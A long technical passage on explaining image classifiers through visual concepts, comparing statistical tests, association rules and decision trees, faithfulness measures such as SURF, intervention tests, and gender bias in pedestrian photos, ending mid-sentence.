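Information gain measures how well a set of patterns captures the distribution of the network's predictions. The first two rows for each task use the same learner, so the difference between them comes from the concepts. On the rooms task, POEM's concepts raised CART's information gain by 57%, while replacing CART with another learner added less than 1%. On the coffee shops and restaurants task, POEM's concepts added 29%. Switching from CART to explanation tables added another 29%, while switching to decision sets added almost nothing.

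The quality of the concepts clearly mattered in both tests, and the choice of learner mattered in only one. However, POEM and the CNN2DT version differ both in how they name filters and in how strictly they decide whether a concept contributed to a prediction, so the comparison can't show which of these affected the results.

Confidence would have pointed the wrong way on the rooms, where CNN2DT's concepts scored highest at 0.94 even though they included buses.

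The learners' strengths also partly reflect what they are designed to maximise. Explanation tables select patterns for their information, and they had the highest information gain on both tasks. Decision sets are optimised partly for support, and they had by far the highest support on the second task. Their patterns on that task matched 41% of the photos on average but had a confidence of only 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing if the network predicted both classes about equally often.

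Averaging over the six settings also hides some variation. A minimum support of 0.2 limits a tree to five leaves, while 0.01 allows up to 100. CART's average of 1.52 concepts per pattern on the rooms may therefore combine very small trees with much larger ones.

With CNN2DT's concepts, one pattern linked a bottle, a cabinet and a chair to "kitchen" with 98% confidence, but all of the top ten used more than one concept. POEM's top patterns linked "bed" alone to bedrooms, "sofa" to living rooms, and "work surface" and "tile" to kitchens. For the second network, they linked shelves to coffee shops and table tops to restaurants.

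In a 2022 demonstration of POEM by Dadvar and colleagues, the bed rule matched 19% of the photos, and the network predicted "bedroom" for 99% of those. If a third of all predictions were "bedroom", the rule covered only about 56% of them. A ranked list of rules makes it easy to overlook that the remaining bedroom predictions need another explanation.

### What filtering costs

Dadvar and colleagues also measured running times on a smaller sample with 500 photos per class. They ran each learner with and without POEM's filter for rare concepts. The times are in seconds:

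| | CART | Explanation tables | Decision sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 10 concepts | 1 | 11 | 541 |
| Rooms, 5 concepts | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Coffee shop or restaurant, 11 concepts | 1 | 11 | 185 |
| Coffee shop or restaurant, 3 concepts | 0.3 | 7 | 4 |

Filtering made decision sets much faster but hardly helped CART, which was already fast, so someone who uses only CART has little reason to filter for speed. Filtering didn't change the patterns found for the rooms. On the coffee shops and restaurants, it reduced CART's information gain from 7.9 to 5.5 and decision sets' from 5.7 to 3.2, while explanation tables stayed at 6.

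This smaller test also suggests that the ranking of the learners in the main test, where the differences were small, may not hold for other samples or settings. On the rooms, explanation tables had the lowest information gain, 24 compared with 30.5 for the other two. On the coffee shops and restaurants, CART came first without filtering and explanation tables came first with filtering. Dadvar and colleagues do not give the minimum support for this test, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

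On the rooms, the full process took 676 seconds with POEM and 2,571 with the CNN2DT version. On the second task, it took 684 and 6,646 seconds, respectively. POEM spent more time mining patterns but much less finding and attributing concepts, so the speed of the rule learner had little effect on the total difference.

### Ambulances and vans in SECA

SECA applies tests, rules and trees to the same table, so it can be used to compare what each one adds. For vehicles, however, Balayn and colleagues report results only from tests and rules. They studied an ImageNet-trained classifier before and after fine-tuning it on ambulances and vans alone.

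The tests gave a clear ranking for each version. For the original network, "stripe" came first with a V of 0.50, followed by a stripe combined with a window (0.50), the vehicle's side (0.46), a mirror (0.44) or a tire (0.44). "Orange stripe" reached 0.38 and "white" 0.20.

After fine-tuning, "light" had the highest V, at 0.61, and "blue light" reached 0.53. "Road" also appeared, at 0.32, which fits the researchers' expectation that fine-tuning would push the network towards backgrounds. Tests are convenient for this comparison because each column has its own score, whereas two trees or two lists of rules may divide the images so differently that it is hard to tell what has changed.

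Some pairs of concepts added information that no single concept could. A view of the vehicle's side was associated with "ambulance" when it included a coloured stripe and with "van" when it included a visible chassis, so the side view alone did little to distinguish the two.

Rule mining also found associations beyond pairs, such as a rule linking a white side, a black tire and an orange stripe to "ambulance". This rule describes an ambulance more completely than a pair does, but it may not be better evidence. White sides and black tires are also common on vans, and the paper doesn't give the rule's support, confidence or lift. Without the confidence of "if orange stripe, then ambulance" for comparison, readers can't tell whether the other two concepts contribute anything.

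Including absent concepts made it possible to describe the network's van predictions directly. Having neither a stripe nor a light was associated with "van", with a V of 0.47. Adding "no light" did not strengthen the association, since "no stripe" alone has a V of 0.50, the same as "stripe". The finding is still useful because a list of only visible concepts would consist mostly of signs of an ambulance.

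Balayn and colleagues also report that a stripe without a light was associated with "van", at a V of 0.44. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. "Stripe but no light" and "neither" together cover every image without a light. If both were associated with "van" at the reported strengths, and the two predictions were equally common, "no light" would have a V of at least 0.72. "Light" would have the same V and should have ranked first for the original network, but it isn't in the published list.

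More likely, annotators seldom marked a light in the original network's saliency maps. The "stripe but no light" column would then be almost the same as the "stripe" column and would be associated with "ambulance". The reported reversal is therefore doubtful. V has no direction, so such a mistake does not show up in the score, whereas rules and tree leaves specify a class.

### The three readouts side by side

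The differences between the methods can be summarised as follows:

| | Statistical tests | Association rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which associations are stronger than chance would easily produce? | Which combinations reliably go with a prediction? | Which few questions reproduce most of the predictions? |
| Data needed | About 300 images for concepts with a V above 0.2, in tasks with two or three classes | Enough matching images for each rule | Usually the most, because each split leaves fewer images per group |
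| Combinations | Only those the analyst adds as columns, in SECA at most pairs | Any length, if the combination is common enough | Any length, but only along the branches that CART grows |
| Absence | Needs NOT columns | Needs NOT columns | Included through the "no" branches |
| Stability | Good for strong, common concepts | The list changes with the support threshold | Two nearly equal concepts can swap places and change the whole tree |
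| Typical error | Chance findings among many tests, or the wrong direction for a concept | Rare rules that look perfect, or many versions of one finding | Deep branches that fit noise, or a correlated concept that disappears |

These properties depend on the settings as well as the method. The explanation tables in POEM, for example, can include absent concepts without NOT columns. A two-level tree can be more stable than a long list of rare rules.

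How reliable a rule is depends partly on how many images it matches. "If stripe and light, then ambulance" held for all 60 matching images. If these are a random sample, one can be 95% confident that the rule holds for at least 95% of similar images. The blue star rule also had a confidence of 1.00, but it matched only 10 images, so the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 74%. Both figures are valid only if the rule was chosen before looking at the data. The uncertainty is greater for a rule that Apriori picked from thousands.

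The tests are a sensible starting point for a table of about 300 images, because they need the fewest images and show correlated concepts separately. A shallow tree can then show whether a concept matters mainly in combination with another. Rule mining is most useful for finding longer combinations of concepts, which the analyst should check on new images.

### How people read rules and trees

A readout also has to make sense to the person using it. The closest evidence for visual concepts comes from Mutahar and Miller, whose crowd workers predicted a bird classifier's output more accurately with a tree than with a linear explanation. They also asked the workers to rate the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The tree scored higher on all five questions:

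| | Tree | Linear | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.11 |
| Satisfaction | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.02 |
| Sufficient detail | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| Completeness | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| Trust | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.55 |

Two of the differences are significant at 0.05, but neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five questions. The analysis excluded 32 of the 102 responses because they were incomplete or took less than ten minutes. Excluding them is a sensible check on effort, but it means the results describe fairly attentive readers.

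Some of the tree's advantage may come from its presentation. It showed the concepts for all four species in one diagram, with example pictures at each question, while readers of the linear explanation had to go through each species separately and compare the weights.

Research on rule sets supports this suspicion. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) found that some layout features strongly affected how efficiently people processed the rules but hardly affected their accuracy. In pilot studies for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), even the choice between "if A, then B" and "B if A" affected both speed and accuracy. The number of lines affected response time, but whether conditions were joined with AND or OR made no significant difference.

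*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes experiments with decision sets about recipes and clinical decisions. The experiments varied the size of the explanation and the use of "cognitive chunks", and measured accuracy, response time and satisfaction. Measuring all three is useful because people may like a format that doesn't help them answer correctly. The results don't show how people would read a rule about stripes and lights, where they also have to decide whether a photo contains the concept.

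In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 laypeople cards with twelve forms of explanation, including rules and trees, for tasks in health, safety, finance and education. The participants discussed the cards, then selected and sorted them. This is useful for designing an interface, but it measures which formats people prefer, not how well they can predict a classifier's output with each one.

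### Comparisons that are still missing

No published study seems to have applied tests, rules and trees to the same visual concepts, scored them with one measure of fidelity, and tested them with human readers. POEM compares three learners on shared concepts but reports neither a fidelity score nor a reader study. SECA uses tests, rules and trees but has no common score for them. Mutahar and Miller measured fidelity and tested readers, but they compared a tree only with a linear model.

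*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) also compares rules and trees on concepts. Its logical rules came from a neural network designed to produce them. They were almost as accurate as the rules from decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, and far shorter. Training the network took only slightly longer than training a decision tree. This is good evidence that short rules can classify well, but accuracy on a task does not measure how well the rules reproduce a separate classifier's predictions.

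*Beyond Local Explanations* (2025) presents a more recent rule method. It blurs parts of an image to find the smallest sets of visible parts that keep the class score at 95% or more of its original value, then picks sets that together cover as many training images as possible. On a dataset of cars, the chosen sets covered 99.3% of the test images. The paper contrasts this approach with SECA's use of Cramér's V but does not run both on the same table.

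Coverage can be high when fidelity is low. Suppose showing only the wheels were enough to keep the classifier's score for both "ambulance" and "van". The wheels would cover every image of both classes but could not be used to predict which class the classifier chose. Coverage can also fall on new images. For kitchens, the set "background, cabinet, wall" covered 15% of the training images but 3% of the test images.

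There is also little evidence on how well readers understand each format when it is used with visual concepts. Researchers have compared people's understanding of decision tables, trees and rules in general, including in a 2011 evaluation cited in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021). A similar study with visual concepts would need to keep the concepts, example pictures and layout as similar as possible across formats.

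The researchers could compare all three methods on a common fidelity score, but they would first have to agree on how to turn tests and rules into predictions. In the vehicle example, one could take the concept with the highest V, a stripe and a light together, and predict "ambulance" whenever an image has it. This agrees with the classifier on 160 of the 200 images, as many as the tree does. For the rules, one could apply the matching rule with the highest confidence and predict "van" when none matches. With Apriori's three ambulance rules, this agrees with the classifier on only 140 images.

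The two shorter rules cause the loss. "If light, then ambulance" has a confidence of 0.81, but the longer rule already covers the images that also have a stripe. Of the 20 images with a light but no stripe, the shorter rule is right for only 5. "If stripe, then ambulance" is right for 15 of the 40 images with a stripe but no light. A reader who applies each rule independently could make the same mistakes, so a user study should include images that match only one of the shorter rules.

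## Checking that the interpretation is faithful to the classifier

Suppose a different classifier predicts "ambulance" whenever a vehicle has a flashing light and "van" otherwise. Of its 200 photos, 100 show a light. A small sticker appears on 90 of the 100 vehicles with a light and on 10 of the 100 without one. The classifier ignores the sticker, but the table looks like this:

| | Predicted A | Predicted V |
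|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 90 | 10 |
| No sticker | 10 | 90 |

The sticker has a χ² of 128 and a Cramér's V of 0.80. The rule "if sticker, then ambulance" has a confidence of 0.90 and a lift of 1.8, and a tree that splits only on the sticker has a fidelity of 0.90. But painting over every sticker would leave all 200 predictions unchanged.

A column for the light would reveal the mistake, because the light has a V of 1 and the sticker adds no information once the light is known. The risk is greatest when the table lacks this column, for instance because annotators missed the light. Recording only concepts in highlighted areas helps, but the highlighted area can include a sticker next to the light, just as it included the coats next to the stamped text.

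### Planting a known clue

One check is to train a classifier on photos with a clue added deliberately, then see whether the interpretation reveals it. Balayn and colleagues did this with their stamped pedestrian photos. Besides the dates, times and cities, they tried white dates for one gender and yellow dates for the other. In the hardest version, neither the colour nor the presence of a time was enough on its own to identify the gender. Photos of female pedestrians had either a white date alone or a yellow date and time, while photos of male pedestrians had either a yellow date alone or a white date and time.

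The table compares some of SECA's values with those one would get by counting every visible stamp, assuming that the genders and variants are equally common:

| Stamps | Concept | V found | V from all visible stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, or date and time | hour | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Date, or date and time | day | 0.24 | 0 |
| White or yellow date | yellow | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| White or yellow date | white | 0.83 | 1.00 |
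| City and time combined | city AND hour | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Colour and time combined | yellow hour | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Colour and time combined | yellow day AND yellow year | 0.37 | 0 |

SECA found every planted clue, including the combinations. It also gave scores above its cut-off of 0.2 to "day" and to "yellow day AND yellow year", which were equally common in both genders. Presumably the saliency maps highlighted these parts of the stamp more often for one gender. This could reflect how the network uses the stamps or an error in the maps, and the scores don't show which.

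The same question arises with the yellow dates. The day, month and year always appeared together, but "yellow year" scored 0.96, "yellow day" 0.82 and "yellow month" 0.81. The network may have relied more on the year, or the maps and annotations may have captured the year more often.

The experiment also depends on the network having learned to use the planted stamps. Balayn and colleagues inferred this from the high training accuracy, but a network could also reach high accuracy by combining the stamps with hair length. Swapping the stamps between male and female photos would be a stronger check, because a network that relies only on the stamps should then reverse its predictions.

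The researchers also made the test easier by annotating the saliency maps themselves. They knew which stamps they had planted, so their expectations could have influenced what they recorded. The stamps were easy to spot and unlike anything else in the photos, so a method that finds them may still fail to distinguish a light from a sticker beside it.

### The fish classifier and the comparison with ACE

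The fish experiment uses a more natural bias. Most of the shark photos show the ocean, the tench photos often show a fisherman near grass or trees, and the lobsters are often on plates. Balayn and colleagues expected that fine-tuning a network on these three classes alone would make it rely more on such backgrounds. They compared it with the original network, which had learned all the ImageNet classes:

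| Concept | V, original network | V, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster claw | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Tench body | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Shark body | 0.82 | not listed |
| Water | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Grass | not listed | 0.58 |
| Trees | not listed | 0.47 |
| Plate | 0.31 (white plate) | 0.35 |

The results fit the expectation, but less closely than the paper suggests. It states that SECA did not identify the background concepts as relevant for the original network, but its results list water at 0.60 and a white plate at 0.31. The published lists also skip many ranks, so a missing concept may still have had a substantial score.

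Parts of the lobster and the tench remained at the top after fine-tuning, so the network had not switched entirely to backgrounds. Without an intervention, it is unclear how much the network used the water. Pasting the sharks onto grass and the tench onto open sea would test this.

Balayn and colleagues also compared two network designs, Inception V3 and VGG16. Seven of the top ten concepts were the same, in a different order. Inception V3's list included shark fins and tench heads, while VGG16's gave more weight to shark heads. The researchers interpret these differences as differences in what the networks learned, which is plausible, but nothing outside SECA confirms it.

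ACE's results for the fine-tuned fish network were much vaguer than SECA's, with concepts such as "white or light grey" and "white or beige" that could come from plates, faces or hands. On the vehicle task, ACE found wheels, which are common to both ambulances and vans according to SECA's frequency analysis. SECA's more specific lists would be more useful to someone who wants to change the training photos.

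That is a good reason to prefer SECA for finding differences between classes, but it doesn't make ACE's concepts unfaithful, because the classifier may use wheels to recognise both vehicles. The comparison would be a better test of faithfulness if it covered the planted stamps, but the paper reports only SECA's concepts for those.

### High fidelity from meaningless concepts

Measuring fidelity on held-out images can reveal an overfitted rule or tree, but it cannot reveal the sticker problem if those images have the same correlation. The sticker tree would still have a fidelity of about 0.90 on new photos from the same source. Its fidelity would fall to 0.50 if half the vehicles with a light and half of those without one had stickers. Testing on images from another source is therefore more informative, provided the misleading correlation is weaker there.

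Even concepts with no meaning can give perfect fidelity. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why. These models keep a trained feature extractor, convert its activations into concept values, and train a new classifier on those values. Suppose that the activations a lie in an m-dimensional space with basis U, and that P contains at least m random directions. The "concept values" are then c = Pa, and in general one can recover the activations from them:

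a = U(PU)⁺c,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The new classifier can therefore reconstruct the activations and apply the original classifier to them.

For example, let the activations be a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, and let the ambulance score be 2a₁ − a₂ = 5. Someone defines two arbitrary quantities, c₁ = a₁ + a₂ = 4 and c₂ = a₁ − a₂ = 2, and calls them "stripe" and "light". The formula 0.5c₁ + 1.5c₂ gives the original score for this and every other image, so its fidelity is perfect even though the names are meaningless.

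Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of the network without a concept layer. Published methods that used real lists of concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. In a table of ones and zeros, many arbitrary columns could still contain enough information to predict the class, even though the table doesn't allow exact reconstruction.

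### Measuring more than the top prediction

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* argues that many explanations look faithful only because researchers test them with complicated surrogates. The measure for ICE, for example, reconstructs the network's activations from the concepts and feeds them back into the network. The measure for ConceptSHAP, another method for finding concepts, trains an extra neural network with about a million parameters to reconstruct the activations. People reading an explanation can't do either calculation, and neither calculation uses the importance scores they see.

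The paper proposes a simpler measure called SURF. If u_ik is the value of concept k in the explanation for class i, and α_ik is its importance, SURF predicts the class score as

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik u_ik.

It compares these predictions with the network's raw scores and probabilities for all classes. The probability error for one image is

½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|,

where p_i is the network's probability for class i and p̂_i is the surrogate's. If the network gives three classes 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and the surrogate gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the top class is the same but the error is ½(0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30.

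To compare the measures, the researchers applied them to explanations whose quality they already knew. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photos of objects. The best possible explanation was an exact copy of the network's final layer. They then replaced its importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts as well. The figures are the percentages of images on which the surrogate and the network agreed on the top class:

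| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the final layer | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct concepts, random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The random explanation scored far higher than the perfect one on ConceptSHAP's measure. ICE's measure did not change when the importances were random. SURF's agreement on the top class also stayed at 97.5% with random importances, but its average probability error rose from 0 to 0.862, where 1 is the worst possible. Agreement on the top class can therefore be high despite large errors in the rest of the output.

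The researchers then used SURF to compare seven methods, each with five concepts per class. Besides ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders, these included MCD, which represents a concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD, which adds an image segmentation model:

| Method | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
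| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Of the other two methods, ConceptSHAP matched the network's top class on 6.3% of the images and CDISCO on 0.2%. No method did best on every task. On a network that detects facial attributes, MCD's explanations matched 96.6% of the network's outputs and the sparse autoencoder's matched 81.9%. On a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's predictions were off by 3.67 years on average.

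Using more concepts didn't reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. One likely reason is that most of these methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "ambulance" may then describe a photo of a piano badly, so the surrogate gets the ambulance score for that photo wrong.

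SURF is a much better test than agreement on the top class, but it covers only the final layer and favours explanations that people can read as weighted sums. It also can't check whether the concepts are named correctly. In the example with two activations, the meaningless "stripe" and "light" would get a perfect SURF score with importances of 0.5 and 1.5. The sanity check did not cover this case, because its random explanations had random importances too.

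### Where the concept examples come from

When a linear probe fills in the table, the pictures used to train it, called the probe dataset, can cause further errors. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2023) had already reported problems caused by the choice of probe dataset. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured these problems using artificial pictures of objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept.

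They call a concept layer faithful if it records the concepts in the image correctly. An interpretation needs more than this, because the classifier may ignore a correctly recorded concept. They checked the layer by replacing the trained classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, which should classify accurately if the concept values are right.

They also tested layers that learned from labels generated by other models, including CLIP, the image model DINOv3, and Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects described in words:

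| Source of the concept examples or labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
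| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy could not be used to detect bad concepts. The probes trained on visually different pictures were 98% accurate on pictures of that kind but only 77% accurate on the task. An analyst who checked only the 98% figure would have trusted the columns.

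Concept accuracy can also mislead. The layer trained with Grounding DINO reached a concept accuracy of 0.85, yet the correct rule did little better than the 0.03 expected from guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are probably absent from any one picture, so a layer that usually predicts "absent" can still be right most of the time.

Random errors in the labels did little harm because they largely cancelled out in training, but systematic errors don't. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the probe learns to recognise water but is listed in the table as "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the size of the labelling errors and their correlation with the network's activations. The correlation alone is not enough, since it was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155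 for DINOv3), which did worst with the correct rule.

Measuring labelling errors requires true concept labels, but analysts can check for a mismatch between image collections without them. They train a classifier to tell the activations of the probe dataset from those of the task images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

When the two collections are indistinguishable, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. When ε is 0.05, d is 1.8, and the concept columns may be unreliable. The correlation between d and the probes' actual errors was above 0.9 across pairs of the four collections of artificial pictures. This check takes little work and is worth doing before using someone else's concept pictures, but a low d doesn't indicate whether the classifier uses the concept.

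### Removing a concept

An intervention changes a concept and records how the classifier responds. For example, one could paint over the sticker in the vehicle's own colour and run the classifier again. If the output doesn't change, that is direct evidence that the sticker wasn't necessary for the classifier's output in those photos. No score calculated from the original table can provide this evidence.

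It is hard to remove the concept without changing anything else. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* lists several attempts. ACE covers the concept with grey, MCD fills the gap with plausible pixels, CDISCO sets some of the network's weights to zero, and CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero. Setting a value to zero may not remove the concept completely, and it may disturb other concepts.

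The altered image or activations may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. A grey rectangle over the flashing light could lower the ambulance score because the network has never processed such a rectangle. In earlier work cited in the paper, researchers modified a model to behave differently on unnatural inputs, which prevented the explanation method from revealing the model's reliance on undesirable features.

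The paper concludes that deletion tests are unreliable and leaves them out of its benchmark. That goes too far when the question is whether a classifier uses a concept. SURF measures how well an explanation reproduces the classifier's output, and a concept can help reproduce that output without affecting it. Deletion at least tests for an effect. A sensible compromise is to remove the concept in two different ways and compare the results with those from covering an equally large area elsewhere in the image.

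CoReX gives an idea of how often rules with high fidelity fail such a test. When Finzel and colleagues switched off the filters in the rules for the rearranged faces, the network's F1 score on new images fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For photos of women and men, switching off the filters in the rules for women lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.81, but switching off those in the rules for men hardly changed it. For slides of colon tissue, where the rules had a fidelity of 0.998, the score stayed at 0.937.

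If removing a concept leaves the score unchanged, the network may never have used that concept, or another concept may have been enough to maintain the score. Suppose a classifier predicts "ambulance" if it detects either a light or a stripe. If a vehicle has both, removing only one doesn't change the prediction, but removing both does. Concepts that often occur together should therefore be removed separately and then together.

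### Building the concepts into the network

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid a separate surrogate by making the concepts part of the network. They insert a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into concept values, and the later layers receive only what the autoencoder reconstructs from those values. The other layers use a design called B-cos, in which each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. The whole calculation from the concepts to a class score then reduces to one weighted sum:

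score for class c = Σ_k w_ck(u) u_k,

where u_k is the value of concept k and w_ck(u) is its weight in this image. Each term is one concept's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. In one example, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

The researchers built versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, each with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. Their accuracy on ImageNet was less than three percentage points below that of the same B-cos networks without a concept layer. The explanations describe these new networks, so an auditor can't use them to find out what an existing classifier does.

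Even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score, they don't show how the score would change without a concept, because the weights depend on all the concepts. Suppose the score is (u₁ + u₂) × u₁, with u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1. The weight of u₁ is 3, so u₁ contributes 6 and u₂ contributes nothing. But setting u₂ to 0 would lower the score from 6 to 4.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also deleted concepts in order of their contribution, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The class score and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices. The comparison with the Sobol indices was somewhat unfair because the large number of concepts limited the researchers to 4 sampling designs, whereas CRAFT uses 32. Even these 4 required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

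In the early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image. These probably represent an average activation rather than something a person could name. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden drop disappeared, but the researchers' contribution scores still ranked the remaining concepts better than the other methods did. This deletion test has the same weakness as CRAFT's, since setting a concept to zero may produce unnatural activations.

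### What readers can miss

Readers can overlook evidence of a spurious artefact even in a faithful explanation. Thirty-eight volunteers rated how easy it was to interpret concepts from FaCT and, for comparison, single channels of an ordinary B-cos network. They saw ten images for each concept, either alone or with maps of the pixels that had activated it. With the maps, the average rating on the five-point scale was 3 points higher for a concept that responded to backgrounds and 2.5 points higher for one that responded to upward curves. People who saw only the images had missed what the images had in common.

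The average gain for early-layer concepts was only about half a point. That figure covers concepts rated 2.5 or less without maps, and a second group would probably have rated some of them higher anyway. The volunteers rated how interpretable each concept was but did not have to say what it was, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that they understood it correctly.

Someone who reads only the rules with the highest support can also miss artefacts. The rule about an artefact at the edge of a face photo covered only a few images. Finzel and colleagues found it by looking at unusually small groups of images that shared the same rules.

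### Estimating a causal effect

Repeating an intervention over many images gives an estimate of a concept's causal effect. For the ambulance probability p_A, the average effect of concept c over n images is

effect(c) = (1/n) Σ_i [p_A(x_i with c) − p_A(x_i without c)].

In the sticker example, the classifier predicts "ambulance" for 90% of the vehicles with a sticker and 10% of those without one, a difference of 0.80. The formula instead compares the classifier's output for each vehicle with and without the sticker. If the classifier's probabilities are always 0 or 1, the result is 0 for the sticker and 1 for the light.

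For stickers, a photo editor is enough to make these pairs. Editing hair length or the shape of a heart on an X-ray requires a generative model, which may change other things too. If the model was trained on photos in which lights and stickers usually occur together, it might remove the light along with the sticker. The estimate would then be 1 for those images, and the sticker would look like the cause. People should inspect a sample of the edited images before trusting the result. Singla and colleagues' mediation analysis narrows the change further by transferring only the activations linked to one concept, but it depends on those links being correct.

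Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If adding a stripe raises the ambulance probability by 0.2 for white vehicles and lowers it by 0.2 for red ones, and both colours are equally common, the average effect is 0. Reporting the spread of the individual effects would reveal this.

### Using associations to choose what to change

Despite the sticker example, association scores are a good way to decide which interventions to try. Removing each of the 3,003 possible pairs in the pedestrian table from 30 photos would take about 90,000 edits, while removing each of the ten most strongly associated concepts from 30 photos takes 300.

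The screen can be lenient, because the intervention will rule out concepts that the classifier doesn't use, like the sticker. Missed concepts are the greater problem. A concept without a column in the table can't be selected, and a rare concept may score too low to be selected even if the classifier relies on it. Testing a few low-scoring concepts and covering random parts of some images would help find clues that the screen missed.

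The number of edited images still limits how strong the conclusion can be. If removing the sticker changes none of 30 randomly chosen predictions, the true rate of change could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. With 100 images, that upper bound falls to about 3%. Comparing class probabilities as well as predictions makes the test more sensitive, because removing the sticker could lower the ambulance probability from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the prediction.

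## Classifiers that rely on gender and other sensitive attributes

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, age or skin tone, that a decision often should not depend on. An image classifier can rely on one in three ways. It may predict the attribute itself from stereotyped cues, for example by labelling everyone with long hair a woman. It may have a different task, such as telling doctors from nurses, and use gender as a clue. Or it may use a proxy, a concept that is correlated with a sensitive attribute but is not one itself, as hair length could be for gender in that task.

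### What evidence each case needs

A gender classifier's predictions are expected to be associated with gender, so the question is which visible features it uses. To show that it uses hair length, one has to change only the hair length in a photo and find that the output changes.

Showing that a classifier relies on gender to separate doctors from nurses requires evidence that its output depends on the person's apparent gender when the clothing, equipment and background stay the same. Showing that it relies on a proxy for gender requires evidence that the proxy affects the output and is more common in one group than in another.

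The image-by-concept table alone may not separate the last two cases. Suppose a classifier predicts "nurse" for everyone with long hair and "doctor" for everyone else:

| | Long hair, predicted nurse | Short hair, predicted nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 160 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| Men | 20 of 20 | 0 of 180 |

Gender has a Cramér's V of 0.70 with the prediction, although the classifier uses only hair length. If it used only gender, hair length would have the same V of 0.70. Here, comparing men and women with the same hair length shows which attribute the classifier uses, but only because the table includes both attributes and some men have long hair.

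The boundary between using gender and using a proxy is less sharp in photos than in a spreadsheet, because a photo has no single "gender" feature to edit, only cues such as the face, hair and clothes. A network that responds to many of these cues together is in effect using gender, while one that responds only to hair length is using a proxy. Editing several cues separately would show which description fits better.

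### Why unequal error rates are not enough

Suppose another classifier recognises doctors only by their white coats. The coat is clearly visible in 90 of 100 photos of male doctors, but in only 70 of 100 photos of female doctors, because those photos happen to be darker. The classifier therefore misses 10% of the men and 30% of the women, although replacing every face would not change any prediction.

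*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) cites an observational study by Rauscher and colleagues on whether mammogram quality contributes to disparities in how advanced breast cancer is at diagnosis. If a classifier made more errors for one group because that group's images were worse, the remedy would be to improve the images rather than remove the group's features from the classifier.

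The unequal errors are still a problem for the people affected, but they don't reveal the cause. Equal error rates can also be misleading, because a classifier that favours men in one class and women in the other may make about the same number of errors for each gender.

### SECA's pedestrian photos

Balayn and colleagues studied the first case, a classifier that predicts gender. They used PA-100K, a collection of pedestrian photos from Hong Kong, and selected 49,000 images with equal numbers of women and men. The labels are binary, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, and they say they found no other dataset.

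They fine-tuned networks on two versions of the photos. The original version put no restriction on which way people faced. In the biased version, all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away, so a network could get the labels right without learning anything about gender. For each version, the researchers annotated 300 saliency maps. The statistical tests gave these concepts, grouped by Cramér's V:

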